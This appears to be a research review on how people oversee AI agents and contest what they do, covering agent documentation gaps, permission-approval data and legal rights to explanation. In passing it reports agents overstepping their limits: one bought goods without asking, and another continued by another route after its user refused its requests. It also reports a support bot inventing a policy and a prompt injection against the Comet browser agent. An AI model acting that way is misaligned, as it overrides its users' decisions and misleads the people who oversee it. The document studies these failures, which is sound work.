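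Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. Each researcher filled in the same fields for all 30 agents, which kept the judgements consistent. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. They used only public material, including what they could see in the products themselves, and did not test whether the agents behaved as described, so a documented safeguard may not work. They wrote "None" where they could confirm that something was absent and "None found" where they could find no information, so a safeguard marked "None found" may still exist.

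An audit of 30 AI agents found no public information for 227 of its 1,350 entries. The gaps were concentrated in the eight fields on safety, which cover matters such as guardrails, test results and known incidents. Of the 240 safety entries (eight for each agent), 135 were empty, or 56 per cent, compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries, or about 8 per cent. Developers evidently can document their products in detail, since they do so for features and prices.

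Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because the sample entry for Claude Code refers to a section on agentic misuse in the system card of the underlying model, Opus 4.5, and according to one passage of the paper, only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card. An agent's safety also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, so a user can't learn from a report on the model whether a shopping agent built on it will ask before paying.

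Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. About 23 per cent replied in some form, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. Companies might therefore have been able to fill some of the gaps by replying.

The AI Agent Index describes agents as of 31 December 2025. Its *Further Details* page invites corrections but still gives that date, so the findings are nearly a year old in a market where products change monthly. They also can't show a trend, because the first index, published in 2025, covered more systems in less depth, and only nine of its fields remain unchanged.

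### Monitoring, stopping, disclosure and complaints

Four of the Index's topics bear directly on contesting what an agent does.

Ten of the 30 agents provide detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Another six show a summary of the reasoning but not a detailed record of tool use. For many of the business products, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether anyone can monitor a single run.

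Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n have none, although they can run on their own. Some business products only let a company stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, which it might hesitate to do over one customer's refund. Four of the browser agents ask for approval only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. The aquarium teacher would have been asked to approve the payment, but the mistake happened earlier, when the agent chose the price.

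Twenty-one agents have no documented practice of telling third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Makers of business platforms generally leave this disclosure to the company that deploys the agent. Website operators may not know either, since six agents present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, so sites can verify their origin. Without some such way to verify an agent's requests, an affected person may struggle to prove that a particular agent did anything.

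The Index contains almost no information about complaints. Staufer and colleagues mention "contact mechanisms" when they describe their categories, but their list of fields has no entry for a contact point or a complaints procedure. The closest field covers schemes for reporting security flaws, which 18 agents have. These schemes are for people who have found a vulnerability, not for a customer who was wrongly refused a refund. Readers therefore can't tell from the Index how many of the 30 agents have a contact point that an affected person could find.

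### Complete documents and usable ones

The best-known scorecard for AI companies, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures how much they disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 on the resources that go into a model (data, labour, computing power), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its distribution and use. The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

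The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and has since fallen, partly because the test changed. Stanford CRFM's web page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the new edition made several indicators harder to satisfy. That edition also added four companies, including the two with the lowest scores. Among companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, which a harder test might explain. Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37, probably because they became less transparent. At least one company stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs published its model's training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

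A high score would help the aquarium teacher very little. A company can earn points for disclosing its water consumption or its crawler's name, but none of the 100 indicators is about stopping an agent. One covers whether users can submit feedback, which falls short of a complaints procedure. Earlier editions scored companies on whether they described their model's risks in a way laypeople could follow, but the definitions of the 2025 risk indicators no longer mention lay readers.

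Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, comes closer to what a user needs. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job, and people read its description when they decide whether to install it. Wen ran a program over 878 descriptions of cybersecurity skills, looking for wording that signals four kinds of help:

| What the description includes | Share of skills |
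|---|---|
| The inputs, tools or evidence the skill relies on | 92.1% |
| The kind of result it produces | 63.0% |
| Its limits | 51.4% |
| An example, such as a sample output | 19.0% |
| All four | 2.3% |

If the four were unrelated, about 5.7 per cent of descriptions would include them all (the product of the first four shares). The actual figure is less than half that, so descriptions with an example seem more likely than others to lack something else. The percentages are approximate because the program searched for headings and phrases, and Wen did not check its results by hand.

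Examples give users something to compare with the agent's work. Wen examined six skills for spotting suspicious network traffic. Only one included a sample output, and it gave a reader enough to set up a simple first check. For the other five, the reader had to search the program code for details such as the exact command or the output format, which a lay user can't do.

### Measuring how hard a document is to read

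The usual test of readability is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

A document that averages 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores 9.75 + 21.24 − 15.59 = 15.4, which is about grade 15, or the third year of university. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025) reports that the average American adult reads at about grade 7.

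Published readability scores for AI documents are close to the score in this worked example. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) examined 101 statements that government agencies publish to tell the general public how they use AI, and found a median reading grade of 14.16. Privacy policies had a median of 14.07, so the statements were much shorter but no easier to read. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI companies' privacy policies also have a median above 14. Those of xAI averaged 5,646 words, which would take most adults over 20 minutes to read. There seems to be no published readability study of the system cards or help pages for agents.

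The formula doesn't measure meaning, so cutting every 25-word sentence in half would lower the grade from 15.4 to 10.5 without simplifying any of the ideas. It also doesn't account for jargon made of short words. The Index's entry for what Claude Code can act on reads "File system, bash commands, MCP", which scores about 7.6, close to the average adult's level. Most adults won't know that bash is a way of typing instructions to a computer or that MCP is a standard for connecting models to tools.

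Readers can rate statements very differently even when the formula scores them about the same. For *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025), people rated how understandable they found short statements about online services, and the average was 7.42. "The service has a no refund policy" got 9.67, while "You cannot delete your account of this service" got only 2.82. The formula puts both at about grade 5 or 6. Perhaps people understood the words of the second statement but not how a service could refuse, or what would happen to their data. A readability score can show that a document is probably too hard, but a good score doesn't show that people understand it.

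### Experiments with cards and labels

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a card, label or help page helps lay people understand an AI agent or stop it. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a one-page card that lists a system's purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards, and an address for reporting problems. The card has a grade 11 reading level, which is easier than the documents above but still well beyond grade 7.

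They recruited 235 people, including 105 chosen to resemble the US population in age, sex and race. Each person read about two invented supermarket systems, one that recognises shoppers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. They had the card for one system and a full report for the other. After reading each document, the members of the public wrote an email asking the company to remove the system, or thanking it for installing it, with reasons. Their results were:

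| | Full report | One-page card |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the email, out of 5 | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| Number of arguments | 1.57 | 2.34 |
| Average time | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability, out of 100 | 49 | 63 |
| Preferred for the task | 30% | 70% |

The difference in quality is large by Cohen's convention (*d* of about 0.9). The study also measured something people did, writing to a company with reasons, which is the first step in many complaints. Two of the researchers marked the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. But the marking scheme gave credit for mentioning risks and safeguards, which the card sets out side by side, so people could score well by repeating points from the card. Nobody tested whether the writers understood those points or would notice a false one. The companies were also invented, so the emails could not change a real decision.

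Bogucka and colleagues cite a study by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found short model cards easier to understand than long ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short ones. Lower trust might be an improvement if the agent is unreliable.

Labels that only warn people have done less well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners. One banner identified the chatbot as an AI, and another added that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The researchers designed the study to detect differences as small as *d* = 0.15, so it probably didn't miss a large benefit. A permanent banner reading "this agent may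 make assumptions" could easily have the same limited effect.

Reassuring labels can improve people's impressions of a product whether or not it is any better. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change their judgements of specific situations, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews research on certification marks, in which some studies found that a mark raised trust and others found no effect. These studies don't measure whether the certified products were better, so they can't show whether any added trust was justified.

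People may not read the documents. Cao, Dong and colleagues interviewed 21 American users for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) and found that published security and privacy information rarely affected which AI tools they adopted. Fourteen mentioned popularity as a main factor, and ten of those took it as a sign that a tool was safe. One reasoned that any problem with a tool as big as ChatGPT would affect everyone. That may be reasonable for data breaches, but a popular agent can still make an error that affects only one customer, such as using the wrong date.

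### Reading on other people's behalf

Defenders of long documents can reply that journalists, researchers and consumer groups will read them so that lay people don't need to. Most people can compare cars' star ratings, though few read the crash-test data. Wan and colleagues argue along these lines when they hope that their index will support policymakers, journalists and investors as well as consumers. Cao's interviewees would probably agree, since they wanted independent evaluations.

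Staufer and colleagues searched the documentation of 30 products and condensed it into entries averaging roughly 500 words. A buyer can learn from these entries that four agents have no documented stop control, which would have taken days to establish alone. Scrutiny can also get companies to publish more. When the Foundation Model Transparency Index asked companies for reports in 2024, they disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, though some have disclosed less since.

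But experts can't summarise what companies haven't published, and 135 safety entries were empty. Experts also struggle with the documents that exist. Aspen Institute's *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (2024) argues that even policy readers need plainer descriptions than model cards usually give. In the supermarket experiment, software developers working from the full report averaged 2.17 out of 5 for their emails and compliance experts averaged 2.31, both lower than members of the public with the card. These experts spent under ten minutes on the task, and an investigative journalist might spend weeks, but expertise alone doesn't make a long document easy to use.

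Intermediaries sometimes help most by testing the product rather than reading its documents. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity that carries out tasks with very little human involvement. Security researchers discovered in 2025 that a malicious web page could get Comet to treat the page's text as commands, which reading the documents would not have revealed.

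A short document can also link to longer ones. Gilbert, Adler and colleagues, writing about AI in health care, argue that model cards and labels need to link to more detailed open information and be tested with users. For an agent, the top layer could be a single page that answers the four questions and gives an example of an assumption the agent makes without asking, such as "if you don't say where visitors live, it may choose the residents' price". The page would link to the full evaluations for anyone who wanted to check. A consumer group could then compare these pages across products, and the teacher would need to read only one before booking.

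## Interviews, surveys and usage data on how people oversee agents

In everyday use, people decide whether to open a trace or read a permission request. Evidence about what they do comes from interviews, surveys and companies' usage records. Most of it concerns programmers, who adopted agents early.

### Watching, switching away and checking less

Before designing Sidecar, Pu and colleagues asked 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company to describe the last times they had waited for an agent. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But eleven said they switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Most evidently did both at different times, partly because they couldn't predict whether a task would take seconds or an hour.

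Participants who watched the agent occasionally caught a mistake, but they mostly couldn't follow its traces. One participant said, "I basically trust it." They trusted the agent because they couldn't evaluate what it was doing at all, not because it had a good record.

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, before running their experiment on silent defects. Participants checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry or when the AI had done well before. One participant examined the system's work at first but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

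Some participants knew they were accepting output without evaluating it carefully. One called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others realized it only later, for example when an AI turned out to have cited an article that didn't exist. Interviews probably understate such lapses, because people can't report errors they never discovered. These interviews also can't show how common the lapses are, because the researchers specifically asked for examples of them.

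### How developers check an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, then drafted a plan with it and split the work into small pieces. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly. A difference in task length may also explain why Pu's participants reported more watching.

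The developers relied on shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. They assumed that the plan accurately described what the agent had done, that code was right if it passed the tests, and that a quick look at the changes would reveal problems. When the material was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

The plan is a weak substitute for the log, since the agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's recordings abandoned over a quarter of their planned steps. Tests are better evidence, but code with a silent defect still passes them. Dhanorkar's team considers the shortcuts necessary adaptations, which seems right for some work. One developer read every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Someone who asks an agent to book a trip has to make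 similar compromises without a test suite to run.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied permission requests, in which an agent asks whether it may run a command, change a file or use some other resource. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer to many of these:

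| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I sometimes skip or cut short my review of the agent's reasoning | 42.1% |

Respondents said they skipped the agents' reasoning because they lacked time, were tired or had too much information to read. These are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom the researchers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so the figures may overstate how closely people check agents. Seventy-three per cent said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6 per cent had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

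Refusing an agent's request is the most direct way to contest an action, but it may stop only that action. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single step, so a user could say "don't do anything that needs my password" rather than only "don't read my password file".

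### What the usage records show

Usage records show what people did without relying on their memory. The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic and cover its own coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users turned on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without manual approval, and how often they interrupted the agent. It counts interruptions per turn. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

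| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action and experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. That fits what the developers said in interviews. But users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so some of the experienced users' extra interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

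The figures also don't show that experience caused the change. The auto-approve data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026. Anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing from the start to let it act without their approval. Following the same users over time would help settle this.

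Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped on its own, and 35 per cent of those stops offered the user a choice between approaches, which is the kind of stop the aquarium teacher needed. However, Claude itself sorted the reasons, and Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

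Claude Code users approve nearly all the individual permission requests they see. Anthropic reports a rate of 93 per cent in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Neither figure counts actions that never produced a request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance.

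Anthropic published the August figures when it announced that a model would now check actions by default in place of the user. It therefore had a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly, and it chose which figures to publish. No other developer seems to have released comparable data.

### Inattention or sensible trust

A 97 per cent approval rate could mean that people click without reading, or that they read and find little to object to. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97 per cent. A careless user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97 per cent, but stops about one harmful request on average.

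The best evidence of inattention is an experiment reported in the August announcement. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

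The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a dangerous command could not damage anything they owned. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2 per cent said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so some testers may have read the command and decided that it didn't matter. Low stakes don't explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent as well, because the stakes were presumably as low at the start. The fall looks more like fatigue or habit, though testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests.

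Salerno and colleagues cite another experiment, by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

There is also some evidence that users' trust in agents is sensible. Anthropic believes that most permission requests are for safe, routine commands, and in a separate sample of tool calls by agents built on its models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. But people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want more detail. A high rejection rate also doesn't prove good judgement, since people in He and colleagues' experiment trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones.

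Probably both explanations are partly right. Approving a routine request without much thought is reasonable, but after doing it fifty times people seem less likely to notice the request that isn't routine. Four kinds of data would help to show how much of each there is:

- **Time spent on each request, by risk.** Users with sensible trust might approve a request to read a file in a second but should slow down when the agent wants to delete something.
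- **Planted requests in real projects.** With users' consent, and with software preventing any harm, researchers could insert unwanted requests at random points and count how many people refuse.
- **Responses to a less reliable agent.** If researchers randomly gave some users an agent that made more mistakes, sensible users would start approving less.
- **What happened afterwards.** Companies could report how often users undo an action they approved, and how often a refused action would have been harmless.

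Anthropic reported that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with an automatic check. The users and tasks may have differed, and a model graded the sessions, so the comparison doesn't establish that the method of approval caused the difference.

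### What the public asks for

Members of the public say they want more control over agents than many developers exercise. Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* reports a survey of 1,050 people in which 77 per cent preferred human approval before an agent acts and 47 per cent wanted to approve every financial transaction themselves. Blackbox ran the survey with Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks and so benefits from concern about security. Even people who sincerely want this control may tire of approving actions. Developers' habits suggest that many would, although people may review payments more carefully than shell commands.

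Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and several other companies, brought together 503 people from the United States and India. Participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They were wary of agents in high-risk medical or financial tasks, but more open to them if the user kept final approval and had privacy safeguards. Participants had discussed the subject before giving these views, so people who haven't discussed it may answer differently.

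Being told that an agent is involved matters most to affected persons because they have no approval button. Most agents in the AI Agent Index had no documented practice of telling them by default. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, most respondents placed primary responsibility on the companies that build AI, ahead of users and regulators. Leaving users to catch agents' errors would go against that view.

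Surveys about generative AI in general give more detail about what information people want. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), 89 per cent of participants wanted some transparency about system prompts, but only 27 per cent wanted the full text, and 23 per cent preferred a summary.

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 ordinary users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on policy. Respondents rated the importance of 13 kinds of information and said whether each was available in a tool they used. The researchers converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, then subtracted the percentage of respondents who said the information was available to get a gap for each kind. The largest gap reported for ordinary users, 55 points, was for an indication of how confident the AI is in its answer. Ordinary users' priorities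 also changed with the task. In a low-stakes example, 12 per cent named the limits on what the system should be used for as one of their three most useful features, compared with 44 per cent for a question about health.

### Information that goes unread

Many people don't know about the documents that companies publish. Only 29 per cent of the ordinary users in Smith and colleagues' survey knew of or had used system cards, compared with 73 per cent of the builders. For model cards, the figures were 32 and 76 per cent. People who know of these documents haven't necessarily read them, and none of these public surveys seems to have asked whether people read an agent's trace before accepting its work.

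Information that few people read may still be useful. Ordinary users who knew of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, but people who find such documents may be unusually interested in them. Comparing readers with non-readers has the same weakness, because careful people are more likely to read a trace and to catch errors by other means. To learn whether unread information would have helped, researchers would have to get randomly chosen people to read it and count the errors they caught.

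Some records are also worth keeping even if hardly anyone looks at them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9 per cent of respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs, although many already skipped some of what their agents showed them. These findings can be consistent, because a log of which files an agent opened may go unread for months until a folder disappears and somebody needs to prove what happened.

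## Experiments, appeals and court cases about contesting decisions

An old log can settle a dispute only if the person who needs it can get it and someone has the power to correct the outcome. Few studies follow people through to that stage. The evidence on whether information gets decisions changed comes from a handful of experiments, some appeal statistics, a few court rulings and disputes that happened to become public.

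### What experiments have measured

In 2023 Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people scenarios about automated loan decisions. They varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision and whether the applicant could contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made it seem fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) treats this result as a challenge to common assumptions about keeping a human involved.

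These are judgements about imagined cases. A customer could rate a refund process as fair because it lets her appeal, then lose the appeal because the reviewer looks at the same wrong toaster order. In a separate paper, *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) criticised most earlier studies for treating explanations as ends in themselves instead of studying them together with the right to contest.

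An earlier experiment found less benefit from appeals. In 2020 Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several ways of appealing against a social media platform's decision to remove content. None of them made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. In their appeals, participants disputed the decision itself, the use of automation, the system's inconsistency and the aim of moderating content. A reviewer who can only restore or remove one post can do little about most of those complaints.

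The supermarket experiment with one-page cards came closer to measuring the quality of a challenge, but it couldn't show whether a challenge would succeed. No published experiment seems to have given people different explanations of an AI agent's decision and then counted successful appeals. Researchers could run such an experiment by planting errors in a known share of the decisions, so that they knew which appeals should succeed.

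### What EU data protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

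*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the Court of Justice of the European Union's main ruling on what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that, according to the Austrian court handling her case, showed very good credit, so the explanation she received didn't match the decision.

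An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be an adequate explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used. For a credit profile, it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

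An agent's raw trace would therefore not satisfy the duty by itself, however complete. A fluent explanation that a model wrote afterwards should also fail if it doesn't describe what happened.

The court's suggestion about different data is a counterfactual explanation, which can leave a wrong input hidden. But the Court of Justice treated checking the data as a separate right under Article 15, which lets people see the personal data an organisation holds on them and check that it's correct. That right doesn't depend on the decision being automated or important. A customer in the EU could therefore ask which purchase date the shop's agent had used, if the shop had recorded it, even when the refusal was too minor for Article 22.

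Organisations can't withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. They must hand the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

CK's case also shows how slow the process can be. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and that decision became final, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce it. She had to sue again, and the EU ruling came more than five years after her first victory. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, the court only interprets the law, so the national court must still resolve the dispute.

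### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR's right is weaker when a human makes the final decision. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice narrowed this gap by treating a credit score as itself a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But somebody still has to establish how much the lender relied on the score. Huang and Grote point out that a person who wants to contest such a decision needs to understand how the human used the machine's recommendation.

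The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that involve AI. RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, whether or not a human was involved. The system must have a listed use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or access to public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

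*Article 86* doesn't mention a right to contest decisions. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must be good enough for consumers to challenge decisions effectively. The article also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the article to have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

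It's also unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk, and the main duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86. Under the current timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, provisions without a special date have applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, interprets the general date the same way.

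Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act formally applies, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which does not apply yet. Someone refused a job today could ask for an explanation, and the employer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The employer might also be able to rely on another amended clause, under which the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

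### Agent actions outside these rights

Both rights concern decisions about a person, which are only part of what agents do. The table shows how the wording seems to apply to some typical cases in the EU, although courts have not yet tested most of them.

| What the agent does | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a loan with no human involved | Yes | Adds little, because the GDPR already gives the right |
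| Scores a job applicant, whom a manager then rejects | Only if the manager drew strongly on the score | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Refuses a refund for a kettle | Doubtful, because the effect may be too small | No |
| Buys its user tickets at the wrong rate | Probably not | No |
| Deletes its user's files | Probably not | No |
| Sends false information to a public body | Not for the public body | No |

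The kettle is doubtful rather than excluded because CK's contract was also worth very little, at €10 a month, though nobody asked the court to decide whether that was significant enough. The last three cases are the most specific to agents. In each, the agent does something that has consequences but doesn't legally decide anything about the person.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

The largest records of appeals come from online platforms. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give its reasons and disclose whether it used automation. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body, though its decisions don't bind the platform.

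The European Commission reports that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions by early 2026, and that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30 per cent. Users challenge only a small fraction of moderation decisions, since platforms report billions a year.

American health insurance shows a similar pattern. The research organisation KFF reported that private Medicare insurers refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those, so appeals at least partly overturned about 9.6 per cent of all refusals. These figures cover human as well as automated decisions.

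Nobody knows how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the others would probably have won less often than 81.7 per cent of the time. But even if they deserved to win at only half that rate, about 36 per cent of all refusals would be uncorrected errors.

A high reversal rate is poor evidence that an appeals process works, because it covers only the decisions people appeal. Suppose a shop's agent refuses 1,000 refunds, 100 of them wrongly, and the people who review appeals always decide correctly. If only ten customers appeal, all of them wrongly refused, the reversal rate is 100%, but the other 90 wrongly refused customers still don't get their refunds.

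| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 10 | 40 |
| Appeals against right refusals | 10 | 60 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 50% | 40% |
| Share of wrong refusals corrected | 10% | 40% |

With the explanation, the process corrects four times as many errors, but a smaller share of appeals succeed. The shop also has to handle 50 more hopeless appeals, which a fair assessment should count against the explanation. Published records can't be analysed this way because they don't show which unchallenged decisions were wrong.

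A reversal doesn't always prove that the original decision was wrong. A doctor may have added a missing document, or a platform may have given way to avoid an argument. Freiesleben and colleagues describe the result of contesting a credit refusal as subject to negotiation.

These figures are only an analogy for agents. A suspended user or a refused patient usually gets a notice, knows who made the decision and has a set way to appeal. The aquarium teacher got no notice that the agent had chosen a price. Platforms can restore a post, and insurers can approve a treatment, but some of an agent's actions can't be reversed. The records also can't isolate the effect of explanations, because platforms have to give everyone reasons, which leaves no comparison group.

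### Disputes over what chatbots and agents did

According to *Beyond Explanation* (2026), people face five kinds of barrier to challenging a decision, but research and regulation focus heavily on one of them, not knowing the reason for the decision. In most of the disputes below, the reasons mattered less than the evidence and the company's response.

The best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a chatbot that gave wrong information, and it predates most consumer agents. Jake Moffatt booked flights after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had told him that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after buying his tickets, but the airline's policy, posted on another page of the same website, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued, among other things, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this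 argument and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chat, which proved that the airline's chatbot had given him wrong information. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, but an explanation would probably have made no difference, since the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

A screenshot is less useful when the dispute is about an action that the user never saw. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking him first. The charge on Fowler's bank card showed the purchase, and his instruction showed that he had asked only for a search. Those two records were enough to establish the agent's mistake, which OpenAI acknowledged.

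An invented explanation can be worse than none when it makes an error look like a deliberate decision, as happened with the coding tool Cursor in April 2025. Users found that it logged them out when they switched computers. Its AI support agent told one of them that this was a new security policy, and some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Cursor had no such policy, and one of its founders apologised and blamed a technical fault.

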